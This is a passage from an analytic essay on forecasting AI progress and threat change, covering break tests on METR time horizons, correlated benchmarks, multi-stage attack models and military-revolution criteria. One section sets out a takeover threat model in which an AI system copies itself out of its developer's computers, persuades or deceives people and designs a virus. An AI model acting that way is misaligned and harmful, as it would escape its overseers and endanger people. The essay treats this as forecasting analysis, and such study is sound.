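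| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

One more year of growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would give about one working week at the slowest of these rates and about five at the fastest.

All three rows include the results from 2024 onwards, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. The doubling time would shrink down the table whether the rate had changed in 2024 or growth had been speeding up gradually since 2019. A forecaster who picks 2024 as the starting year after seeing the table has also searched for a break without adjusting the threshold.

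The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. On its earlier task set, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, with an interval from 129 to 211 days. With the new tasks, the estimate fell by a fifth to 131 days, while the doubling time for the full series barely changed. The new estimate is just inside the old interval, so chance could account for the difference.

The early evidence for a faster rate was weak: according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR first suggested a speed-up in 2024 based on only six data points. By early 2026 the evidence was stronger, and the post estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means a doubling every 110 days, roughly midway between METR's two faster figures. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training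 by trial and reward) took up a sizeable part of developers' spending on computation.

Later estimates of the doubling time are about four months. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success. Four months is about 122 days, which is closer to METR's figure for the period since 2023 than to its 89-day figure. These estimates support neither a further acceleration during 2026 nor a return to seven months, though METR's task set was by then too easy to settle the question.

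### One study, two measures, one break

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used a much more careful search in *TasteVal*. They wanted to measure how well AI systems design experiments, separately from how well they write code. In each of eight AI research tasks, the tested model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run has 40 hours on one graphics processor. Human experts did the same tasks under the same limits, and the models are compared with the best human attempt at each task.

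The study's compute multiplier compares how much processor time the expert and the model need to reach the same score, so a model that needs half the expert's time has a multiplier of 2. Its performance multiplier compares only their final scores. Jaffe and Sherburn tested for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side, and they set the threshold for detecting one by running the same search on 3,000 simulated series with no break.

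| Measure | Largest F | Chance of so large an F without a break | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute multiplier | 26.5 | under 0.1% | 14 months before December 2025, 3 months since |
| Performance multiplier | 7.2 | 12% | 14.6 months throughout |

The performance multiplier shows why the correction for searching over break dates matters. With 17 models in the fit, an ordinary Chow test at a date fixed in advance would give an F of 7.2 a p-value of about 0.008. Anyone who picked the best date and then used the usual threshold would have reported a second break.

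The two measures come from the same runs by the same models, so they disagree because they count different things. Between GPT-5.2, at the fitted break, and Opus 5.5, the best model in the study, the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30. This is probably because long runs have diminishing returns. Once the expert's score is rising slowly, a model that does slightly better reaches the same score many hours sooner. Forecasters should probably give more weight to the compute multiplier if they want to know how fast AI research will go, and should prefer the final scores if they want to know what AI researchers can achieve in a fixed time.

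The break in the compute multiplier is fairly robust. It also appears when Jaffe and Sherburn plot the measure against the Epoch index instead of calendar time, so faster general progress doesn't fully explain it. The date of the break is less certain. When they resampled tasks and runs, the break fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and on that of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. Given this uncertainty about the date, the doubling time since the break could be from 1.7 to 5 months.

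A forecast can depend heavily on such a result. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their new rate into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the new trend continues and that progress on tasks for a single processor carries over to research at the leading laboratories.

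### Placebo dates

Someone who thinks a famous event changed the trend can test for a break at its date and may well find one. A useful check is to run the same test at placebo dates, when nothing notable happened. If the evidence for a break is just as strong at those dates, the result at the event's date is no evidence that the event mattered.

In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested for a break in the relation between AI patents and public interest in AI, measured by Google searches. They treated each month of 2022 as a possible break. Four months contained milestones, including the releases of DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, and the other eight were placebos. For each month, they checked how much better two separate models, one for the year before and one for the year after, did than a single model for both years. The improvement was largest for February, a placebo month,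 and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked eleventh out of twelve.

ChatGPT may still have had an effect. Patents appear long after the research behind them, so they were unlikely to respond within a year. Two-year windows that start a month apart also share nearly all their data, which makes it hard for any one month to stand out. And on another measure in the same paper, the size of the shift in the fitted relation, ChatGPT's month ranked first. But the check does show how easily a forecaster could have gone wrong, because February's result alone, paired with some announcement from that month, would have looked like quite good evidence of a break.

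The same check would take little work for AI capabilities. An analyst who attributes the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models could run the test for every month from 2022 to 2025 and report where September 2024 ranks.

### A break or a curve

A break test compares the fit of two straight lines with that of one. Two lines also fit better when the true trend is a smooth curve, so none of these dates is proof that a break occurred. The invented scores came from two lines, yet a quadratic curve, on which annual growth rises by 2.7 points each year, fits them better. The curve leaves an RSS of 35, compared with 46 for the best pair of lines, even though the pair has an extra parameter.

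Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, points out that if a trend keeps steepening, a break test with enough data will always reject a constant rate and return a break date, even though nothing happened then. Rejection therefore shows that the rate has varied, but the estimated date need not mark an event.

Climate researchers had a practical reason to care. One team, with temperatures up to 2023, had found no detectable acceleration in global warming. Another, with one more year of data, found it with over 98% confidence. Vera-Valdés therefore tests for curvature directly, with the equation

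*temperature = a + b × t + c × t log t + other influences + noise*

where *t* is time. The term *t log t* grows faster than a straight line but more slowly than *t* squared, so it allows a rising rate of warming without requiring the rate to climb by the same amount every year. If the rate is constant, *c* is zero. The other influences are El Niño and the sunspot cycle, which could otherwise make a few warm years look like acceleration. Vera-Valdés also runs the test with *t* squared and with a power that the data determine.

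With data from 1970 to 2025, *c* is significantly above zero in all five of the main temperature records, and the version with *t* squared gives the same result. The result from the version with a free power is in the same direction but less certain, because the shape of the curve also has to be estimated.

To find out when the acceleration became detectable, he repeated the test with the data available at the end of each month from 1990 to 2025. That makes 432 tests, so he raised the threshold until the chance of any false alarm among them was 5%. Acceleration became detectable in mid-2023 in one record, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third, and it is not yet detectable in the other two. Warming could have begun to speed up much earlier than these dates, which only mark when the evidence became strong enough. When he tried other starting years between 1955 and 1980, the set of records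 that passed the test changed, just as METR's doubling time changes with its starting year.

A curvature test can't distinguish a break from a smooth curve either. On the invented scores, which contain a real break, it rejects a constant rate even more strongly than the Chow test. Its advantage is that it supports only the more modest claim that the rate has risen, and doesn't give a date that might lead people to look for a cause.

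A forecaster testing whether the rate of AI progress has changed should usually take logarithms first. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes looking for a positive third derivative, which means that a capability's acceleration is itself increasing. His detector had a false alarm rate of 5% to 15% on simulated data, and he had no suitable real data to try it on. But ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, also has a positive third derivative. Orban acknowledges that his criterion doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times, but a change in the rate of an exponential trend is a change in its doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling is a straight line, which curves upwards only if the doubling time shrinks.

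The best way to tell a break from a curve is to wait for more results. After a break, growth continues at the new rate, while on a quadratic curve the rate keeps rising. In the invented example, two lines with the break at year 4 predict a score of 200 in year 12, and the quadratic predicts 245. The Epoch index now has later results, and its growth since 2024 has stayed at around 14 to 16 points a year, which fits a single change of rate better than a curve that keeps steepening. The compute multiplier in TasteVal had less than a year of data after its fitted break, and all the checks on it refit a model with a break date, so its doubling time may instead have shrunk smoothly.

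### Stacked S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* bases its plateau forecast on a rival account of METR's series, which it models as the product of two S-curves, each steepest at its inflection point. The researchers, at the Wharton School, use one curve for the base capability of language models and the other for the reasoning that developers have added since 2024. The reasoning curve is still climbing while the base curve levels off, so their product can look like one continuous exponential.

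A single S-curve fitted to METR's data up to November 2025 has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. In the version with two components, base capability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. This version's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it and approaches a plateau.

The single S-curve fits the past horizons more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. The comparison is unfair, as the paper says, because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while the S-curve was fitted to the horizons themselves.

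A rough check against later results shows that the single S-curve has failed. An S-curve is at half its maximum at its inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that point on the single curve. The curve therefore implies a maximum of less than twice GPT-5's horizon, or about 7 hours on METR's new tasks. Opus 4.6 exceeded that in the month the paper appeared, though only barely on the private tasks. METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and GPT-6 Astra's is even longer, according to Faisal.

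The version with two components predicted no slowdown relative to METR's exponential before July, so it should not be faulted for the lack of one before then. Extending GPT-5's horizon at one doubling every 196 days gives about 7 hours by July on the old tasks, or about 11 on the new ones. Actual results passed that level in February, so both forecasts were too low even before they diverged. Since July, GPT-6 Astra's results and the steady growth of the Epoch index have shown no plateau, but a few months is a short test, and the predicted slowdown was gradual at first.

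The theory also has trouble explaining the evidence from 2024. When the effects of technologies multiply, their growth rates add. With three equally steep technologies, as the first, second and third level off, the combined rate falls from three units to two, then to one, then to zero. The paper's own proof has this property. With a fixed set of technologies, doubling times should therefore lengthen well before the plateau, but METR's shortened. The theory can explain this only if the newer technology climbs more steeply than the old one, which is possible because reasoning was new and developers were investing heavily in it.

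The exception for another breakthrough also makes the forecast hard to refute. The Wharton researchers reasonably leave it to people who know the field to judge the chance of a breakthrough, but if growth continues, a defender of the forecast can always say that one must have happened. For a fair test, someone would have to write down beforehand what would count as a breakthrough.

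## When several capabilities improve together

According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Google's announcement of Gemini 3 included a table in which the model led on nineteen tests. Nineteen improvements may be only slightly stronger evidence than one that something has changed, because the same advance can raise all the scores. Their combined effect on harm can still be large, especially if an attack needs several of the improved skills at once.

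### What five good results are worth

Suppose a new model scores 1.5 standard deviations above the trend on each of five tests. (A standard deviation measures how far results typically scatter around the trend.) A single score would be that high by chance about one time in 15. If the random variation on each test is independent of the others, the average of all five would be that high by chance only about one time in 2,500.

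But the tests probably share some sources of error. The same model took all five, perhaps with the same generous time limit, and its developer may have trained it on similar questions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* indicators are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation *r*. Then

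*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is the square of its standard deviation. Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. Averaging correlated results reduces it by less, and the effective number is the number of independent results that would give the same reduction. Five indicators with a correlation of 0.8 have an effective number of 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Chance would then produce the five good results about one time in 20. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation a thousand of them are equivalent to no more than 1.25 independent tests.

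The *r* in the formula is the correlation between the indicators' errors, and what counts as an error depends on the question. If forecasters want to know whether a model is more capable in general, they are trying to measure what all the scores share. The errors are what remains in each score, and they may be nearly independent, so five tests could provide almost as much evidence as five independent ones. But if forecasters want to know whether hacking, chemistry and persuasion have each advanced for separate reasons, a general improvement is a shared source of error, and the same five tests may provide little more evidence than one.

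Published correlations between AI tests are an imperfect input for the formula. Epoch AI compared the model rankings from about 15 tests and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. With a correlation of 0.73, fifteen tests would be equivalent to 1.3 independent ones under the formula. But Epoch warns that release dates inflate these correlations, since a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test.

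A shared upward trend can make scores on two tests highly correlated even when departures from the trend are unrelated. Suppose both scores rise by 10 points a year, with independent scatter around each line that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the scores is 0.89 for models released evenly over five years, but 0.25 for models from a single year. In both cases the correlation between surprises is zero, because a model that beats the trend on one test is no more likely than any other to beat it on the second. To decide how much weight to give several surprises, forecasters should subtract each test's trend first and correlate what remains.

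### One or two dimensions in the test scores

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If all the tests are equally correlated, the effective number of tests is 1 divided by the first component's share of the variance.

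Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated AI models as if they were people taking an intelligence test. For 19 models and five well-known tests, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores, which makes the five tests equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. In people, the first component of a set of cognitive tests typically accounts for 40% to 60%. An earlier study of 591 AI models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found 66%. Epoch AI used a broader set of newer tests and found about half, which would make them equivalent to about two independent tests. The share depends on which models and tests are included, but all three studies of AI models found one large component.

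Epoch's second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and the others were consistent with noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at operating computers and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised this pattern as "Claude", and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

The reason one component dominates is less clear. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to provide them. AlphaGo fits the contingent world because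 it was superhuman at go and could do nothing else. Early language models look more like the deep world, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

Threat forecasters would interpret the same scores differently depending on why capabilities improve together. If the cause is deep, meaning that many skills rely on a shared underlying ability, better coding scores are a warning about skills that nobody has tested. If the pattern is contingent on developers paying to improve many skills at once, better coding scores are a warning only about the other skills they are paying for, and general progress could stop if the money ran out. Epoch suggests giving models an unusual test that their developers could not have prepared for, and checking whether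 the results follow the general component. However, outsiders can't see a model's training data, so it is hard for them to know which tests would be unusual for it.

A model can also be better at one skill than its general capability suggests. The index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts a score for each model on each test, and Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Someone worried about hacking has reason to watch for gaps like these, because they provide information that the other tests don't.

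Krakauer's data also show signs that the general component has weakened. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.90 to 0.43. If that fall is real, five simultaneous gains used to count as 1.1 independent gains and now count as 1.8, so they deserve more attention than before.

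A statistician might caution against relying on this result, because with four models and four tests, the first component would account for around 60% of the variance even if the scores were completely unrelated. Some of the tests were also close to saturation by then, so there was little but noise left to correlate. Krakauer himself notes that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

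### What a shared break date adds

A break test on a single series often leaves the date uncertain by months, and a longer series doesn't help much. If growth changed in the spring, results from five years earlier help estimate the old rate, but only results close to the break can show whether the change came in March or in May.

Several series together provide more results close to the break than one series does. In *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*, Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998) showed how to calculate a confidence interval for a break date that several series share. The interval narrows as more series are added, but not as the series get longer. They applied the method to growth in three European countries, and to consumption, investment and output in the United States.

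When the breaks are equally large, the interval shrinks in proportion to the effective number of series. In the idealised case of independent noise, four series would cut a 12-month interval to three months, and five would cut it to less than two and a half. Correlated noise removes most of that gain. Five series whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 would cut the interval only to about 10 months.

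*Common breaks in means and variances for panel data* (Bai, 2010) shows how well the method can work when the noise is independent. Bai simulated series of ten observations in which the average shifted after the fifth, by a different amount in each series. The date was hard to find from one series, but with a hundred the method found it every time. The method also works when some of the series don't shift, and when the shift comes after the ninth observation, leaving only one result from the new regime. Bai points out that this could help people identify a new regime quickly.

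AI tests probably don't meet Bai's condition that errors be independent or only weakly correlated, because one strong model can raise dozens of scores on the day of its release. Bai's method would date that release precisely, but if the next models fell back towards the old trend, no new regime would have begun. Bai also assumes that a break has occurred and estimates only its date, so a precise date is not evidence of a break.

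It also doesn't show that the series broke together. If each series has its own break date, Bai's method in effect estimates the average of those dates, which could be a month when none of them broke. Oka and Perron (2017), in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*, noted that earlier work had assumed a shared date and that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed a way to test this. Their test compares how well a model fits the data when every series must break on the same date with how well it fits when the dates can differ. The test's starting assumption is that the date is shared, so with short, noisy series it may fail to reject that assumption simply because there are too few data.

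Even a break date that several series share doesn't identify the cause. In *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets*, Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine looked for a common break in financial series from developing countries. They could date the breaks accurately, but the breaks often didn't coincide with the official reforms that opened the markets to foreign capital, and usually came later. A law that permits foreign investment has little effect until foreigners invest. The April 2024 break in AI progress, by contrast, came before the reasoning models that supposedly caused it.

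The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) describes a case where a common cause is more plausible. The trends in global temperatures and in radiative forcing (the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate) both changed around 1960, and statisticians developed a test of whether the two changes coincide. Physicists already knew how forcing would affect temperature. The survey also covers breaks that follow each other closely in a known order. For threats, such a sequence may be more informative than simultaneous breaks, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool. If AI causes more attacks, test scores should show a break first and reported attacks soon afterwards.

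Two measures can also show a change in trend at the same time because they share a flaw. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises this possibility for the 2024 acceleration in both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons. People design AI tests to separate current models from those they expect soon, so the tests change along with the models. If the new tests of 2024 didn't fit the S-shaped curve that the index assumes for every test, the index could have risen faster even if progress hadn't sped up. METR's measure doesn't depend on the same curve-fitting across dozens of tests, so a single flaw would have to affect the two measures in rather different ways to explain both accelerations. The possibility of a shared flaw is a good reason to count the accelerations as less than two pieces of evidence, but a weaker reason to dismiss both.

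### Chains, bottlenecks and substitutes

Simultaneous gains are less informative when they have a common cause, but they are just as useful to an attacker. Suppose an attack has five independent stages that must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each stage succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. If each stage's success rate rises to 90%, the attack's rises to 59%. Making each stage 1.8 times as reliable therefore makes the attack 19 times as likely to succeed.

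The more steps a task has, the more steeply the chance of completing it rises as each step becomes more reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. If each step succeeded 50% of the time, the chance of completing all 32 would be about one in four billion. At 90% per step it is 3%, and at 99% it is 72%. A count of completed attacks therefore behaves like an all-or-nothing test score. Whether the steep rise is a regime change depends on the forecast, as it did with DES. A forecast based on the individual steps still works, but one based on the record of completed attacks may well fail.

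Some attacks work differently. In a bottleneck model, the weakest stage sets the result, and improvements elsewhere have no effect. This model suits questions about volume. If software finds a thousand victims a week but a gang can negotiate with only ten, finding two thousand adds nothing. In a substitution model, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. An attacker who is bad at breaking into software but good at writing convincing emails can trick an employee into giving up a password. The simplest substitution model takes the average of the stages.

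The table applies all three models to the same invented data.

| Success at each stage | Multiplicative | Bottleneck | Substitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four stages at 50%, the fifth at 5% | 0.3% | 5% | 41% |
| Four stages at 90%, the fifth at 5% | 3% | 5% | 73% |
| All five stages at 90% | 59% | 90% | 90% |

Four capabilities improve together between the first two rows. A forecaster who assumes multiplication would report that successful attacks had become ten times as likely, though still rare. One who assumes a bottleneck would see no change, and one who assumes substitution would say that most of the danger was already present. When the fifth capability catches up, the first two forecasters would see an eighteenfold rise, while the third would see a rise of about a quarter.

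An experiment could help to choose between the models by giving attackers expert help with one stage, raising its success rate from 50% to 90%, and measuring the effect on the whole attack. If the other four stages are at 50%, the multiplicative model predicts a gain of 2.5 percentage points, the bottleneck model no gain, and the substitution model 8 points. If the others are at 90%, the predicted gains are 26, 40 and 8 points, respectively. The experiment would therefore test whether help with one stage is worth more when the others are strong. Records of failed attacks are a cheaper source of evidence. Failures spread over many stages suggest a chain, while failures concentrated at one stage suggest a bottleneck.

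The attacker's goal also affects how much reliability matters. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it almost never fails, with scientific discovery, where any success rate at all could be transformative. An attacker who can try thousands of targets and needs to succeed against only one can tolerate frequent failure, while an attacker with a single chance at a well-guarded target needs reliability closer to an autopilot's.

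### The last missing capability

Some people who worry about AI taking control from humans argue that the danger could appear suddenly even if every skill improves gradually. To succeed, an AI system might need to copy itself out of its developer's computers, persuade people, design a virus and do AI research. It is safe while it lacks one of these capabilities, but the others keep improving, so it is already very good at them when the last one arrives. On this view, a long wait for the last capability isn't reassuring, because it makes the eventual jump in danger larger.

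In the table's last two rows, success rises from 3% to 59% when one capability catches up, but the rise is only as sudden as that capability's own improvement. This is because overall success in the multiplicative model is proportional to the success of any single stage. If the fifth stage takes five years to climb from 5% to 90%, the whole attack takes the same five years to climb from 3% to 59%. The missing capability could arrive suddenly if it is itself a long chain of smaller steps, like the 32-step attack. Defenders of the argument do say that each dangerous skill might emerge quickly from gradual progress, but that claim needs separate evidence for each skill.

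The point about waiting is partly right. If the first four stages have reached 99% by the time the fifth reaches 90%, the attack succeeds 86% of the time, compared with 59% with all five at 90%. But the danger also comes later, and whether the delay helps depends on how defenders use it.

One reply is that the capabilities are correlated. If a general ability drives them all, the last should trail the others only slightly, so there would be no long wait for one missing skill. The rise would still be steep, because multiplication has the largest effect when all five stages improve together.

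Correlation within attacks makes the rise gentler because overall success starts higher. Suppose an attack has five stages and half of all targets are badly defended, so that each stage succeeds 90% of the time against them. The other half are well defended, and each stage succeeds only 10% of the time. A test across all targets would find that each stage succeeds half the time, and multiplying those averages would give an overall success rate of 3%. The true rate is almost 30%, because the successes are concentrated on the weak targets. If every stage then improved to 90% against all targets, overall success would double to 59%, whereas multiplying the averages would have predicted a nineteenfold rise.

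People can also supply whatever the AI system lacks. If a human expert can do the fifth stage with 80% success, the attack succeeds 5% of the time when AI has a 50% success rate at each of the other four stages, and 52% of the time when that rate is 90%. AI progress on the fifth stage then adds little to the chance of success, and the large rise comes earlier than the argument implies. This reply is fairly strong for criminals and governments that use AI as a tool. It is weaker for a system acting against people's wishes, although such a system might hire or deceive people who have the skill. The reply also doesn't address the number of attacks. If only a few hundred people can do the fifth stage, they limit the number of attempts, and an AI system that could do it would remove that limit even if it were no more skilled than they are.

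Attackers can often retry a failed step, too. If an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success per try, three independent tries at each stage give an overall success rate of 51%. Raising the chance per try to 90% can then at most double the overall rate. This calculation doesn't hold if the tries aren't independent, and a system that fails because it doesn't know something will probably fail the same way three times.

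Retrying is also risky, because each failure gives defenders a chance to notice. If a failed try ends the attack with probability *d*, and the attacker otherwise tries again until the step works, then

*chance of passing a stage = p ÷ (p + d × (1 − p))*

where *p* is the chance that a single try succeeds. For five stages, this gives

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Each try succeeds 50% of the time | Each try succeeds 90% of the time |
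| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3% | 59% |
| 50% | 13% | 76% |
| 10% | 62% | 95% |

The top row is the simple product, where any failure ends the attack. Good detection keeps successful attacks rare while AI systems are unreliable, but it also makes the rise in successful attacks steeper as the systems improve. With poor detection, much of the harm happens before the systems improve. A low number of past attacks is therefore a particularly poor predictor of future attacks where defenders have relied on catching attackers' mistakes, because more reliable systems make fewer mistakes.

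## Criteria for a changed threat environment

Defence analysts have long faced a similar problem in deciding whether new weapons have changed war itself or only made the old way of fighting more effective. The debate grew quickly in the United States after the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait with remarkably few losses. Many observers thought they had seen the start of a "revolution in military affairs". The definitions from this debate are a good source of criteria because analysts could test them against centuries of cases.

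### Krepinevich's definition

Andrew Krepinevich, then an army officer, wrote *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), an early assessment for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. His best-known definition of a military revolution appeared in 1994 in *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest. By that definition, armed forces build new technologies into a significant number of their systems and combine them with new ways of operating and organising. This "fundamentally alters the character and conduct of conflict" and dramatically increases military effectiveness, often by a factor of ten or more.

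The definition has four elements. In the case of tanks, technological change meant better engines and radios, and systems development meant building them into a vehicle that could fight. Operational innovation was a new plan for using such vehicles in battle, and organisational adaptation was a new kind of unit to carry out the plan. Krepinevich considered each element necessary but none sufficient. In the cases he studied, all the major armies got the new technology fairly quickly, and those that fell behind had usually failed to develop the plans and units.

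He did not require the change to be quick. The move from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about half a century. He compared a revolution to water freezing, where the water cools steadily but turns to ice at a particular temperature. This is the same idea as a smooth curve crossing a critical level, and it has the same weakness, because nobody knows the critical level for warfare beforehand.

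### Why the Gulf War fell short

Krepinevich judged that the Gulf War did not meet his criteria, even though it was quick and overwhelming. American forces had shown no dramatic change in doctrine and no major new units or organisations. He also noted that they dropped roughly nine thousand laser-guided bombs, about as many as in their 1972 "Linebacker" air operations over Southeast Asia. The bomb count is weaker evidence than the lack of new doctrine, because it measures how much the forces used a technology, not what they achieved with it.

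Krepinevich thought a revolution had begun but was still in its early stages. He compared the Gulf War to the Battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where nearly 500 British tanks broke the German lines on a 12-kilometre front within hours. British commanders had made no plans to exploit such a breakthrough, and many of the tanks broke down. A spectacular result can therefore come years before a regime change. In AI misuse, a similar case might be a startling attack by a group that cannot repeat it.

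### Hundley's test and the signs to watch for

*Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (Hundley, 1999), a study for the RAND research institute, proposed a test that doesn't require a measure of effectiveness. A military change counts as a revolution if it makes a core competence of a leading power obsolete or irrelevant, creates a new core competence in a new dimension of warfare, or does both. A core competence is a basic ability that a set of military capabilities depends on. Battleship fleets depended on accurate long-range gunfire, which aircraft carriers made obsolete by attacking from 100 to 200 miles away. Intercontinental missiles created a new competence, the ability to destroy cities on another continent.

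This has an advantage over Krepinevich's definition for forecasting because the analyst must name the ability that has stopped working. For DES, that was the ability to keep secrets, which it lost in 1998.

Hundley also wanted to spot revolutions before they reached the battlefield. An invention may be hard to notice, but its supporters then have to persuade commanders and run experiments, and much of that happens in public. He suggested watching the press, the arms market and military research programmes for signs that weaker armed forces might be looking for a way to leapfrog stronger ones, or that leading forces might be trying to discredit an idea that threatens them. He knew of only two 20th-century revolutions that gave no public signals beforehand, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft, and he wasn't sure that stealth counted.

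These signs are weak evidence that a revolution will arrive. Hundley thought there had probably been as many failed revolutions as successful ones. Nuclear-powered aircraft had enthusiastic supporters in the 1950s, but the engine was too heavy to fly. Electromagnetic guns worked in tests, but parts of the barrel wore out quickly, sometimes after a single shot. If failures produce the same signs as successes, a forecaster who sees the signs should give a candidate revolution only about an even chance of succeeding.

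Hundley's approach was to follow each candidate for years and set specific hurdles for it to clear. He also suggested that fierce opposition from leading forces makes a revolution more likely, but this idea needs particular care because experts also object fiercely to bad ideas.

### France in 1940

Both definitions use the German defeat of France in 1940 as a model case. According to Krepinevich, the British and French armoured forces together roughly equalled the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. Hundley says the French had more and better tanks. But the French spread their tanks across all their divisions to support the infantry, while the Germans concentrated theirs in a few panzer divisions. The Germans planned to break through at one point and drive deep into the rear, coordinating the tanks by radio and supporting them with dive bombers.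 They broke through at Sedan on 13 and 14 May, reached the English Channel on 20 May, and defeated France in six weeks.

All four of Krepinevich's elements were present, but his tenfold standard is hard to apply. He describes a major increase in effectiveness without giving a number, and it isn't clear what he should have counted. He says only that the increase is "often" tenfold, so he doesn't need a number, but a standard this loose excludes very little.

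Hundley's test gives a clearer result. The French army's core competence was defending prepared positions with infantry and artillery, and the German method made it irrelevant. Signs of this had been public for more than a decade. In British exercises on Salisbury Plain in 1926, an armoured force advanced 25 miles and wrecked the defenders' position while German observers watched. Germany used the method against Poland in 1939. Many generals, including German ones, still doubted it until the breakthrough at Sedan.

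The strategist Colin Gray (2006) argues in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* that the German success also depended on extraordinary incompetence in the French High Command, and on some infantry units fighting very well in an old-fashioned way. If so, the 1940 victory makes the new method look more effective than it would have been against a well-led opponent. But the method had already succeeded in Poland, and it came close to defeating the Soviet Union in 1941 and 1942, so French mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

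Metz and Kievit (1995) point out in *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs* that the Soviets copied German methods of armoured warfare and eventually used them to win. Germany's advantage lasted only a few years, but armoured warfare remained. A forecaster therefore has to estimate separately how long the first user will stay ahead and how long the changed threat environment will last.

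### Biddle's case for continuity

Stephen Biddle has been one of the main critics of claims that technology has revolutionised war. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he rejected both of the usual explanations of the Gulf War's outcome, the Coalition's technology and Iraq's shortcomings. He restated his alternative in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), arguing that skill and technology had interacted to keep Coalition losses extraordinarily low. If he is right, nobody should expect the same weapons to produce the same result when the gap in skill is smaller.

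*Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023) uses tank losses to argue that drones and precision weapons have not transformed warfare. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their initial tanks in the first year and a half of the war, and many commentators concluded that the tank was obsolete. But Germany lost 113% of its starting stock of tanks in 1943 and 122% in 1944 (it kept building more), and few people drew that conclusion then.

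Biddle also compared casualties per hundred artillery rounds. The figure was about two in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine, which he describes as an almost linear rise of around 0.05 a year. The Ukraine figure relies on the Ukrainian government's estimate of Russian casualties and on an assumption that artillery caused 85% of them.

Three points are very few for a trend. A straight line through the two world wars predicts about six casualties per hundred rounds in Ukraine, and an exponential curve predicts between ten and eleven. The actual figure is between these two predictions. These numbers can't rule out a modest change of rate, but they give little support for a sharp break.

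The comparison is less convincing as evidence that nothing important has changed. Biddle's own explanation is that armies adapt by jamming guided weapons, spreading out, and making more use of cover and concealment. The new weapons still weaken an army that has to do all this to keep its losses at the old level, because dispersed and hidden troops find it harder to attack. Likewise, if companies suffered as many successful cyber attacks as before but had to spend five times as much on defence, the number of attacks would not show how much worse the threat environment had become.

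### Revolutions by definition

Estimates of how often military revolutions happen depend on how the term is defined. Krepinevich found as many as ten since the 14th century, or about one every 65 years. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler, whose work Metz and Kievit discuss, found only two in history, because they required a whole civilisation to change. Metz and Kievit accept both counts by distinguishing major revolutions from minor ones. This resolves the disagreement over terms, but a forecaster has no usable base rate until someone specifies which kind of revolution is in question.

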